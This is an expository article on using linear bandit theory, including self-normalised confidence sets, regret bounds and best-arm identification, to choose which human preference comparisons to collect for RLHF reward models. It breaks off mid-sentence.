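# Linear bandits and best-arm identification for collecting preference data

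## Why treat preference collection as a bandit problem?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the language model then trains to produce responses that score highly. Each comparison takes someone's time, so developers have to choose which comparisons to collect. One family of methods makes this choice using bandit theory, the study of choosing among options with unknown payoffs when each trial gives information only about the option tried.

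### From labels to a reward model

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a labeller preferred. Labellers often produce several labels at once by ranking more than two responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a team of about 40 contractors and a dataset of about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine responses to rank for each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 labels. These are less informative than the same number of separate labels, because comparisons from one ranking are so correlated that when OpenAI shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. The labels are also noisy, as trained labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

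The cost of a label depends heavily on the task. For the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reward models, each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators working on deliberately difficult queries needed about seven minutes for a plain choice between two long responses; at that pace, 100,000 labels take more than 11,000 hours. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that commissioning human preference data costs $1.30 to $1.55 a label, against one or two cents when language models both write and judge the conversations. The case for choosing questions carefully is therefore strongest on tasks where people, perhaps expensive experts, have to answer, and there is much less to gain where a model's judgment is good enough.

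Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into probabilities. Write $r(x,a)$ for the reward of response $a$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a labeller prefers $a$ to $a'$ is

$$P(a \succ a' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2.5 gives it 92%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them, and comparisons cannot determine the zero point. This form of the model also assumes that all labellers share one reward function and that they disagree only by chance, but some of the disagreement among OpenAI's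 labellers may come from people wanting different things.

The bandit theorems need something more definite than "a function", and the usual assumption is a linear reward:

$$r(x,a) = \phi(x,a)^\top \theta^*.$$

Here $\phi(x,a)$ is a list of $d$ numerical features that the learner can compute for any response, and $\theta^*$ is a list of $d$ unknown weights that the learner must estimate from labels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of preferring $a$ to $a'$ is $\sigma(z^\top\theta^*)$, where $z = \phi(x,a) - \phi(x,a')$ is the feature difference. The model uses no other information about the pair, so estimating $\theta^*$ is logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

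Assuming that rewards are linear means fewer labels are needed. The InstructGPT prompts came with between 132,000 and 297,000 responses, and estimating a separate reward for each would take several labels per response. Under the linear assumption there are only d unknowns, and a label on one pair also gives information about every other pair whose z points in a similar direction.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, suggest getting the features from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. The remaining network turns a prompt and response into a vector, and $\theta^*$ takes the place of the removed layer's weights. Liu and colleagues list the vector's length as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The theory assumes that the network stays frozen, but engineers often attach a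 scalar output to the language model and train the whole thing end to end, so $\phi$ changes as the labels come in. Theorems about known, fixed features therefore apply to a simplified version of the reward model that people actually use.

### What the bandit framing adds

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several arms and sees a random reward from that arm alone. The learner usually has to balance exploring uncertain arms against exploiting those with high expected reward (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026, *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*). In a linear bandit, each arm has a feature vector, and its expected reward is the dot product of that vector and an unknown parameter vector.

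Much of this carries over to preference collection. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat the prompt as the context, a whole response as one action, and a human comparison of two actions as a "duel". Answers arrive over time, so the learner can use earlier answers to choose the next question. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this adaptive, online form of RLHF from the offline form, where the learner has a fixed dataset it can't influence. A learner that buys labels can choose the prompt as well as the responses, whereas many bandit learners can't choose the context.

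Adaptive choice also requires its own theory, because textbook error bars can fail when each question depends on earlier answers and the data are no longer an independent sample. Bandit theorists have built confidence sets that remain valid for such data. A confidence set is a region that contains $\theta^*$ with a stated probability.

The payoffs in a bandit problem fit preference collection less well. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts a medical trial with the testing of cosmetics. In a trial for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers, so each trial's payoff counts. A company testing several formulas for a cream cares about the one it finally sells. Labelling looks much more like the cosmetics case, because reading a terrible response takes a labeller the same few minutes as reading a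 good one.

(There is another bandit in RLHF, which invites confusion. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT against its finished reward model, the language model answered a random prompt and received a score as its payoff. That is a bandit too, but with no labeller in it.)

### Four responses, five goals

Take one prompt with four responses and two features, and let the true weights be $\theta^* = (1, 0.5)$.

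| Response | Features | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1.5 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| C | (0, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −1.0 |

Suppose for now that a labeller can give a noisy score to a single response, so that each response is an arm, and that the learner has T = 100 labels. An arm's gap Δ is the best expected reward minus the arm's own expected reward. The gaps are 1.0 for B, 1.1 for C and 2.5 for D. "Learning well" could mean any of five things.

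1. Low cumulative regret. Add up the gaps of all the arms tried along the way. A learner that tries each response 25 times has a cumulative regret of 115. One that tries A 70 times and the others 10 times each has 46.
2. Low simple regret. After the last label the learner recommends one response, and its simple regret is the gap of that response: 0 for A, 1.0 for B. The trials themselves cost nothing. With many prompts, preference papers usually take the worst case over prompts and call it the suboptimality gap.
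3. Identifying the best response within a fixed budget. The learner gets exactly T labels and tries to minimise the probability of recommending anything other than A. Recommending B is as bad as recommending D.
4. Identifying the best response at fixed confidence. The learner must be right with probability at least 1 − δ, say 95%, and decides for itself when to stop. It tries to minimise the expected number of labels.
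5. Predicting the winner of every pair. There are six pairs here, and the learner has to get the sign of $z^\top\theta^*$ right for all of them.

The two identification goals follow the definitions in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014). The pairwise goal is the one that *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) sets for a reward model. That paper uses fixed confidence, though one could equally fix the budget.

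### Succeeding at one goal and failing at another

With comparison feedback, a learner can settle a pair by asking about it repeatedly and taking the majority answer. Labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time, so eleven labels bring the chance of a wrong majority just under 5%. The reward difference between B and C is 0.1, so labellers prefer B only 52.5% of the time, and the same certainty takes about 1,100 labels. Labels on other pairs also carry information about $\theta^*$, but in this example they wouldn't settle the order of B and C with fewer labels than asking directly. After a few dozen labels, a learner can therefore have zero simple regret and have correctly identified A as the best option, but still be more or less guessing about the order of B and C.

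Zhao and Jun use an example like this to argue against the suboptimality gap. They argue that a reward model has to judge the relative quality of all the responses, not just pick the best one. This seems right for RLHF in practice, where the language model in training produces many mediocre responses that the reward model must also score. But mistaking C for B lowers the reward by 0.1, and a learner that tries to order every pair correctly may use most of its budget on a difference that hardly anyone would notice. If the reward model is used only to pick the best of several finished responses, the order of B and C does not matter.

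A learner with low cumulative regret can still have high simple regret. It soon concentrates on the arm that looks best and rarely revisits the rest, so it has little evidence to correct an early mistake. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with three or more arms and yes/no payoffs, the smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger the learner's simple regret must be for some ordering of the arms. The best cumulative regret grows like the logarithm of T, and a learner that achieves it has simple regret that shrinks at best polynomially in T. Trying every arm equally often does badly on cumulative regret but makes simple regret shrink exponentially in T. Equal sampling therefore has lower simple regret when T is large, but with few trials, strategies with low cumulative regret can still do better.

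Even simple regret and identification can lead to different judgments of the same recommendation. If we remove A from the table and the learner recommends C, its simple regret is only 0.1, but C is not the best response.

Fixed-budget and fixed-confidence identification are different problems. Most labelling projects have a budget, such as a contract for 10,000 comparisons, so they face the fixed-budget problem. A project that keeps paying for comparisons until it reaches 95% confidence faces the fixed-confidence one. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier show that with two arms and yes/no payoffs, the best fixed-budget strategy reaches a given small error probability with fewer samples than the best fixed-confidence strategy. For three or more arms, *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2026) proves that the fixed-budget problem has no "complexity" for a broad class of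 payoff distributions, meaning roughly that no single strategy is the best possible on every instance.

### Random questions and uncertain ones

The usual practice is to pick pairs at random, which Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) describe in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* as popular but inefficient when labels are few. In the example, random selection picks each of the six pairs with probability one sixth, regardless of what the learner has found out so far. Uncertainty-driven selection computes a confidence interval for each pair's reward difference and picks the pair with the widest interval. The interval is wide when z is long and when earlier questions have provided little information along its direction.

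Suppose the learner starts with equal uncertainty about both weights and treats each label as a noisy measurement of the reward difference, with starting variance and noise variance both equal to 1. It first requests a label for A against D, because that pair has the longest z. This label reduces the uncertainty along the direction (2, 1), and the widest interval now belongs to B against C, whose z is almost perpendicular to that direction. Random selection would be unlikely to pick these two pairs in its first two draws. The first choice is still slightly odd because A against D is the pair whose winner is easiest to predict, at 92%, though this can't be determined before any labels are collected.

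Das and colleagues give the most direct argument against random selection. They construct a case with N prompts, all but one of which share the same feature difference. With far fewer than N labels, random draws will probably miss the odd prompt, and the fitted reward model then scores the wrong response to that prompt well above the right one. The suboptimality gap stays large, while the bound on the gap for their uncertainty-driven rule shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. But the reward model trained on random draws is right on the other N − 1 prompts, so it would be close to perfect if judged by the share of prompts it gets right. It fails here because the suboptimality gap counts only the worst prompt.

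So whether the learner should ask about the most uncertain pair depends on its goal. The theorems behind such rules concern cumulative regret, simple regret or identifying the best arm, and people use these rules to collect data for training a reward model. We therefore need to know which of the five goals the theorems cover and which one preference collection needs.

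## How certain can a learner be when it chose its own questions?

A learner that asks about the pair with the widest confidence interval needs a formula for that interval. The formula is simplest when labels are noisy numerical scores, so that label number $t$ is

$$y_t = x_t^\top \theta^* + \eta_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the feature vector of the query and $\eta_t$ is noise. For a query about a pair, $x_t$ is the feature difference z and the label is a noisy measurement of the reward difference. (Yes/no comparisons need a logistic version, which comes later.)

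### The ridge estimate and the fixed-design interval

Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector. After T labels the solution is

$$\hat\theta_T = V_T^{-1}\sum_{t=1}^T x_t y_t, \qquad V_T = \lambda I + \sum_{t=1}^T x_t x_t^\top.$$

The penalty λ > 0 makes the problem solvable before the learner has asked about every direction, but it also pulls the estimate towards zero. The design matrix V records how much the learner has asked in each direction. For example, with two features and λ = 1, if the learner makes 90 queries along the first axis and 10 along the second, V is diagonal with entries 91 and 11.

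The uncertainty about the reward of x is proportional to $\|x\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$, the unscaled width. In the example, this width is $1/\sqrt{91} \approx 0.10$ along the first axis and $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$ along the second. Multiplying the width by a number called the radius gives the half-width of the confidence interval, so we still need to find the right radius.

Substituting the model for $y_t$ into the estimate splits the error in two:

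$$x^\top(\hat\theta_T - \theta^*) = x^\top V_T^{-1}\xi_T - \lambda\, x^\top V_T^{-1}\theta^*, \qquad \xi_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t x_t.$$

The second term is the bias from the pull towards zero. If $\theta^*$ has length at most S, this bias is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}\,S$ times the unscaled width. Now suppose someone wrote down all the queries before seeing any labels. Then V is not random, and the first term is a sum of independent noises with predetermined weights. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation R, so is this sum, with a standard deviation of at most R times the unscaled width. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

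$$|x^\top(\hat\theta_T - \theta^*)| \le \|x\|_{V_T^{-1}}\Big(R\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S\Big).$$

The number of features does not appear in the radius. For R = S = λ = 1 and δ = 5%, the radius is 3.72.

### When answers steer the questions

Suppose an arm has a true reward of 0, and its labels are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner asks about it once. If the answer is +1, it asks once more; otherwise it moves on to other arms. The arm's average label is −1 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and +1 with probability 1/4, so the expected average is −1/4. The average is biased even though each label is unbiased, because the learner stops after a first label of −1 and never collects the labels that could offset it. In the formula above, V now depends on the noise, and the weights in the sum are no longer fixed in advance.

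The problem does not go away with more data. In *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) simulated two arms that both had a true reward of 0.3, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The learner followed the ε-greedy rule, which picks an arm at random with probability ε (here 0.1) and otherwise tries the arm that looks best. Over 5,000 runs of 1,000 labels each, the rescaled error of the least-squares estimate was far from a standard Gaussian, so textbook intervals were invalid. The share of labels that went to one arm had two peaks, because early luck decided which of the two equal arms the learner favoured. A classical theorem of Lai and Wei guarantees Gaussian errors if the suitably rescaled design matrix converges to a non-random limit, but it does not converge to one here.

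In 2011, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári pointed out in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* that three earlier papers had made errors by overlooking the dependence between past data and future queries.

However, in the linear model, the narrower interval still applies to a learner that always asks about the pair with the largest $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$, provided the list of candidate pairs is fixed. V doesn't depend on the labels $y_t$, so the learner could write out its whole sequence of questions before the first answer arrives, which makes this a fixed design. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) cites earlier work in which a rule of this kind achieves nearly optimal simple regret. A learner needs a different interval if it drops responses that look bad, favours ones that look good, stops when it is confident enough,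 or gives less weight to pairs whose winner seems predictable (as some logistic rules do), because these decisions depend on the answers.

### The self-normalised bound

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári dropped the requirement that the queries be independent of the noise. Their theorem allows any rule for choosing $x_t$ that uses only earlier queries and labels. The noise must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma\eta_t}\mid \text{past}\big] \le e^{\gamma^2R^2/2} \quad\text{for every number } \gamma,$$

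where "past" includes the current query but not its label. This condition forces the noise to have mean zero given the past, with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t ≥ 0 at once,

$$\|\xi_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}^2 \le 2R^2\log\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}}.$$

After t labels, $\xi_t$ is the noise sum defined above and $V_t$ is the design matrix. The notation $\|\xi\|^2_{V^{-1}}$ means $\xi^\top V^{-1}\xi$, the determinant of a symmetric matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, and logarithms are natural. The bound is called "self-normalised" because the noise is measured relative to $V_t$, which comes from the same data.

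Adding the bias gives the confidence set

$$\|\hat\theta_t - \theta^*\|_{V_t} \le \beta_t, \qquad \beta_t = R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S.$$

The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate, long in the directions that the learner has asked little about. If it contains the true parameter, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the reward of any x lies within $\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ of its estimate, for all x simultaneously.

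The proof is short. It appears in full in Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári's *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011). (Readers who look it up should know that its Corollary 1 has a misprint: the exponent of the starting matrix's determinant should be −1/2, not +1/2.) The first step is to fix a vector ν and define

$$M_t(\nu) = \exp\Big(\frac{\nu^\top\xi_t}{R} - \frac12\sum_{s=1}^t(\nu^\top x_s)^2\Big).$$

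The process $M_t(\nu)$ starts at 1, and label $t$ multiplies it by $\exp\big(\eta_t\,\nu^\top x_t/R - \tfrac12(\nu^\top x_t)^2\big)$. Once the learner has chosen $x_t$, the quantity $\nu^\top x_t$ is a fixed number, and the noise condition with $\gamma = \nu^\top x_t/R$ makes the expected multiplier at most 1. So $M_t(\nu)$ is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, is at most its current value. This holds whatever rule produced $x_t$, so the learner can choose its queries based on earlier labels.

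A large $M_t(\nu)$ means that noise has piled up along ν. The trouble is that the worst direction depends on the noise, so nobody can name it in advance. The second step therefore averages $M_t(\nu)$ over all ν, weighted by a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $I/\lambda$. The average is still a supermartingale that starts at 1, and completing the square in the integral gives it explicitly:

$$\bar M_t = \Big(\frac{\det(\lambda I)}{\det(V_t)}\Big)^{1/2}\exp\Big(\frac{\|\xi_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}}{2R^2}\Big).$$

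The exponent contains the quantity to be bounded. The determinant ratio in front makes the bound looser, because the bound has to cover all directions instead of only the right one.

The third step is Ville's inequality. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For example, a gambler without favourable odds has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one coin into twenty. So with probability at least 1 − δ, $\bar M_t$ stays below 1/δ for all t, and taking logarithms gives the theorem. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) still uses the same exponential process, with λ = 1.

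### The interval in numbers

In the example, det V = 91 × 11 = 1,001 and det(λI) = 1. With R = S = 1 and δ = 5%, the radius is

$$\beta = \sqrt{\log 1001 + 2\log 20} + 1 \approx 3.59 + 1 = 4.59.$$

| Interval | Radius | Half-width, first axis | Half-width, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries fixed in advance | 3.72 | 0.39 | 1.12 |
| Queries chosen adaptively | 4.59 | 0.48 | 1.38 |

With two features, allowing for adaptive queries widens the intervals by about a quarter. Neither interval is much use along the second axis, because the assumption S = 1 already confines each weight to between −1 and 1. An interval that extends 1.38 either side of the estimate rules out nothing more unless the estimate is more than 0.38 from zero. If the learner had split its 100 queries evenly between the axes, the half-width would have been 0.66 along each.

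Part of the width comes from overestimating the bias. The bound allows 0.10 for bias on the first axis and 0.30 on the second, but the bias here can be at most 1/91 (about 0.01) and 1/11 (about 0.09). A learner could use those smaller numbers and keep the guarantee.

### What adaptivity costs

The cost grows with the number of features. If no feature vector is longer than L, then

$$\log\frac{\det V_T}{\det(\lambda I)} \le d\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{\lambda d}\Big),$$

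with equality when the queries have full length and spread evenly over d perpendicular directions. The adaptive radius therefore grows roughly like $\sqrt{d\log T}$, while the fixed-design radius does not depend on d at all. This is the extra factor of about √d.

Suppose d = 768, the length of the smallest GPT-2's feature vector, and T = 10,000 labels are spread evenly over unit-length features, with the other settings as before. The adaptive radius is 46, about twelve times the fixed-design one. Since widths shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$, matching the fixed-design width would take around 150 times as many labels. The adaptive half-width is 12.3 in every direction, although the assumptions already place every reward between −1 and 1. Even the fixed-design half-width is 1.0, as wide as that range. At this scale the theorem gives no information about the actual size of a reward, but it is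 still useful for showing how the width depends on d, T and the choice of queries.

The comparison slightly favors the fixed-design interval, because it covers only one direction while the adaptive interval covers all directions at once. But when the queries are fixed, the learner can cover a finite list of directions by dividing δ by the length of the list. For simultaneous 95% confidence about a million pairs, this raises the fixed-design radius from 3.7 to only 6.9.

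Could a cleverer proof remove the factor? Not in general. Lattimore, in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, built a case in which no estimator does substantially better. The true weights are either all zero or consist of a first weight of 1 followed by d random ones, with equal probability, and the statistician wants to know the first weight. The d later coordinates of each query follow a fixed schedule. The first coordinate is chosen adaptively, so that the predicted answer under the second hypothesis is exactly zero, just as it is under the first. The answers then never favour either hypothesis. The best guess for the first weight stays at 1/2 and is always wrong by 1/2, while the queries keep enlarging V in that direction and the unscaled width keeps shrinking. For λ = 1 and n observations spread evenly, the squared error divided by the squared unscaled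 width averages

$$\frac14\Big(1 + d\log(1+n/d) - d + \frac{d^2}{d+n}\Big).$$

With a fixed design, this ratio would stay bounded by a constant. Here it is about 329 for d = 768 and n = 10,000, so the typical error is 18 times the unscaled width.

Lattimore's proof works in continuous time, where data arrive as a stream instead of one label at a time. Hu and Simchi-Levi have since proved a discrete version for kernel regression, which replaces the d features with possibly infinitely many. In their version, the information gain, which is the largest value the log-determinant could reach, replaces $d\log T$. They construct a kernel and a query rule for which, with probability at least 6/11, the error at a point chosen in advance exceeds the unscaled width by a factor on the order of the square root of the information gain. Nobody yet knows whether this factor is necessary for two popular families,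 the Matérn and squared exponential kernels.

These are worst cases, with rules designed to hide the answer. A sensible labelling rule isn't designed that way, so its errors may be much closer to the fixed-design ones. The lower bounds show that no narrow interval holds for every rule, so a narrower one has to use something about how the learner chose its queries. Some bandit algorithms do this by collecting data in stages, so that fixed-design intervals hold within each stage. Lattimore notes that such modifications generally perform worse in practice.

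### Validity at all times

The interval also holds simultaneously after every label, so a learner can recompute it at any time and stop as soon as it is narrow enough, as fixed-confidence identification requires. The fixed-design interval does not allow this, because a learner that keeps asking about one arm and recomputes a 95% interval after each label will eventually, with probability 1, get an interval that excludes the true value. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm.

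An older way to guarantee validity at all times is to divide the permitted error among the time steps, for example in proportion to $1/t^2$, which adds a logarithmic term to the radius. Ville's inequality makes this unnecessary. If T is fixed in advance, the same proof with Markov's inequality gives exactly the same radius, so a learner with a fixed budget gains nothing by giving up validity at the other times. The radius in the two-feature example is 4.59, but it would be about 120 under the formula that Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved in 2008, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues quote it.

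### The elliptical potential lemma

A radius alone doesn't show that learning makes progress. For that we also need the unscaled widths to shrink, and a short lemma guarantees this for the queries that the learner actually makes. Later guarantees all rest on it. Write $w_t = \|x_t\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$ for the unscaled width of query t just before its label arrives. If no $x_t$ is longer than L, then

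$$\sum_{t=1}^T \min(1, w_t^2) \le 2\log\frac{\det V_T}{\det(\lambda I)} \le 2d\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

The proof follows the determinant as queries come in. Query t adds $x_tx_t^\top$ to the design matrix, so

$$\det V_t = \det(V_{t-1})\,\det(I + uu^\top), \qquad u = V_{t-1}^{-1/2}x_t.$$

All eigenvalues of $I + uu^\top$ are 1 except one, which is $1 + \|u\|^2 = 1 + w_t^2$. Each query therefore multiplies the determinant by $1 + w_t^2$, and after T queries

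$$\log\frac{\det V_T}{\det(\lambda I)} = \sum_{t=1}^T\log(1+w_t^2).$$

The first inequality holds because $\min(1,a) \le 2\log(1+a)$ for every $a \ge 0$. The second holds because the eigenvalues of $V_T$ sum to at most $\lambda d + TL^2$, and the product of $d$ positive numbers with a given sum is largest when they are equal.

In the two-feature example, the squared widths are 1, 1/2 and so on down to 1/90 along the first axis, and from 1 down to 1/10 along the second. All together they sum to 8.0, which is below the lemma's two bounds of 13.8 and 15.7.

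The minimum with 1 is needed because a small λ can make the first few widths very large. *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) proves that, for features of length at most 1, the number of queries with $w_t$ above 1 is at most $\frac{2d}{\log 2}\log\big(1+\frac{1}{\lambda\log 2}\big)$, however large T is. If λ is at least L², no width exceeds 1 and the minimum is unnecessary.

So the squared widths of the $T$ questions sum to only about $d\log T$, and their average shrinks like $d\log T/T$. A learner can't keep asking questions it is very uncertain about, whatever rule it follows. But the sum includes only the questions it asked. If a learner uses all 100 queries on the first axis, the lemma holds even though the unscaled width along the second axis is still 1.

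### The assumptions, and which of them can go

Linearity is the most doubtful assumption for language models. If the true reward differs from the best linear function by up to ε, estimates from adaptively collected data can be wrong by an amount of order $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$, where √d is about 28 for 768 features. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this error. Kernel methods allow many more reward functions, but their confidence intervals widen with the information gain, which for some kernels grows like a power of T instead of a logarithm.

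The learner must also know an upper bound on the noise scale R. This is easy for bounded labels, since noise confined to an interval of length 2R satisfies the condition. A yes/no label minus its probability lies in an interval of length 1, so R = 1/2 works. For unbounded noise with heavier tails, Khamaru and colleagues correct the least-squares estimate by adding a weighted sum of its prediction errors, with each weight computed before the corresponding label arrives. The corrected estimate has approximately Gaussian errors under much milder conditions on the noise. But their theorem covers only the limit as T grows with d fixed, so it guarantees nothing at a particular T, least of all when d is in the hundreds.

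A bound S on the length of $\theta^*$ is harder to justify, because the learner would have to know the size of the weights before estimating them. According to *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2026), the algorithm proposed by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues needs this bound, but OLSOFUL, a 2022 variant based on ordinary least squares, does not. Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm starts by estimating the length of $\theta^*$. It achieves the best possible worst-case regret up to a constant factor, but only if the available arms fill an ellipsoid, which a handful of responses to a prompt do not.

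The last assumption is that the noise has mean zero given everything that came before. Labellers can easily violate it. Someone who has just read three awful responses may be generous to the fourth, and a tired labeller may make similar mistakes for an hour. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (Abélès, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) allows such dependence if it fades. It requires that the expected noise, given only the data up to m labels ago, is at most $\phi_m$, which decreases as m grows. The proof divides the labels into m interleaved groups and splits the permitted error among them. Labels within a group are at least m steps apart, so each group behaves almost like the supermartingale above.

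The resulting squared radius is roughly m times larger, with an additional term proportional to $t\phi_m$, and the learner must ignore the most recent m labels when it chooses a query. If the dependence fades exponentially with a time constant of τ labels, the regret bound grows by a factor of about τ, up to logarithms. This increase is manageable if moods last for ten labels but severe if they last for a thousand. If a labeller misreads the guidelines for the whole project, the expected noise never returns to zero, no choice of m helps, and the interval shrinks around the wrong weights.

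## What does a low-regret guarantee say about the data?

Bandit theorists developed these confidence sets mainly for algorithms meant to earn high rewards while learning, so most theorems about linear bandits bound cumulative regret. Anyone applying such a theorem to a labelling project needs to know whether low regret also means informative data.

### Choosing the arm with the highest upper bound

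The standard low-regret learner is optimistic. Before query t it takes the confidence set $C_{t-1}$ computed from the earlier labels and solves

$$(\tilde\theta_t, x_t) = \arg\max_{\theta\in C_{t-1},\;x} x^\top\theta.$$

The rule picks the arm with the highest reward under the most favourable weights still consistent with the data. For a given arm, this reward is $x^\top\hat\theta_{t-1} + \beta_{t-1}\|x\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$. This is the upper end of the arm's confidence interval, so the rule is called linear UCB, or LinUCB, for "upper confidence bound". With a short list of responses, the learner computes this number for each one. Zhang and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the maximisation when the arms fill an ellipsoid.

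An arm can have a high upper bound because its reward is high or because the learner knows little about it. Choosing it costs little in the first case, and in the second the label narrows the interval. The regret bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues makes this precise. Suppose the confidence set contains $\theta^*$, and let $x^*$ be the best arm. The learner could have picked the pair $(\theta^*, x^*)$ but preferred $(\tilde\theta_t, x_t)$, so the regret of query t satisfies

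$$r_t = x^{*\top}\theta^* - x_t^\top\theta^* \le x_t^\top(\tilde\theta_t - \theta^*) \le 2\beta_{t-1}w_t.$$

The last step holds because $\tilde\theta_t$ and $\theta^*$ both lie within the radius of the estimate. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then $r_t$ is also at most 2, so $r_t \le 2\beta_T\min(1,w_t)$ as long as the radius is at least 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the potential lemma then bound the cumulative regret $R_T$:

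$$R_T \le \sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^T r_t^2} \le 2\beta_T\sqrt{2Td\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{\lambda d}\Big)}.$$

The radius contributes a factor of about √d and the lemma contributes √(dT), so the regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms.

For two features and T = 10,000, with the other settings as before, the radius is at most 5.8 and the regret bound is about 6,800. If the arms are all the vectors of length 1 and the best reward is 1, picking arms at random gives a regret of about 10,000, so the bound is a modest improvement. With 768 features, the bound only drops below the regret of random picking after about a billion queries.

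The bound is much smaller if a fixed gap Δ separates the best arm from all the others, as it does for a short list of responses without ties. Each query then costs either nothing or at least Δ, so $r_t \le r_t^2/\Delta$, and summing the squares gives

$$R_T \le \frac{8\beta_T^2 d}{\Delta}\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

This grows only like a power of log T.

### Why nobody can do much better

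Without a gap, regret of order d√T is the best possible for some sets of arms. *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback* (Dani, Hayes and Kakade, 2008) proves this for a product of circles, where the features come in d/2 pairs and the learner chooses a point on a circle for each pair. The learner incurs regret of order √T in finding the best point on each circle. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for ellipsoids, which include the unit ball. An earlier proof for the ball used only weights very close to zero, whereas theirs shows that there is a hard problem near every possible $\theta^*$.

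To sketch the proof, let the arms and $\theta^*$ all have length 1, so that an arm's regret is $1 - x^\top\theta^* = \frac12\|x-\theta^*\|^2$. Suppose the learner knows $\theta^*$ except for a small offset, either +h or −h, in each of d directions. With noise of standard deviation 1, finding one of these signs takes queries whose squared components along that direction sum to about $1/h^2$, and these components add regret of the same order. A learner that doesn't find the sign will guess it wrong about half the time, which adds regret of order $Th^2$ over T queries. The two amounts are equal when $h^2 = 1/\sqrt T$, and each is then of order √T. With d such directions, the total regret is of order d√T.

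A handful of responses to a prompt forms a short list of arms, not a ball or a product of circles. For such lists, which may change from round to round, some algorithms that collect data in stages achieve regret of order √(dT), up to logarithms, which is again the best possible in the worst case.

### From cumulative to simple regret and back

A learner with low cumulative regret can always make a decent recommendation by picking one of its T queries at random and recommending that arm, as Bubeck and colleagues point out. Its expected simple regret is then exactly its expected cumulative regret divided by T, so a linear learner with regret of order d√T has simple regret of order d/√T. In the two-feature example, dividing by T turns 6,800 into 0.68.

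If each query comes with a new random prompt, the learner can instead recommend the selection rule it used at a randomly chosen query. The same averaging bounds simple regret averaged over prompts. It doesn't bound the suboptimality gap, which is measured on the worst prompt, because a learner can choose very badly on a rare prompt without adding much to its cumulative regret.

The converse fails, because very low cumulative regret forces higher simple regret, as the first section mentioned. Bubeck and colleagues' theorem gives the exact trade-off. If a learner's expected cumulative regret is at most a constant times ε(T) for every choice of yes/no payoffs, then for any three or more arms with different success rates, all below 1, some ordering of the arms gives

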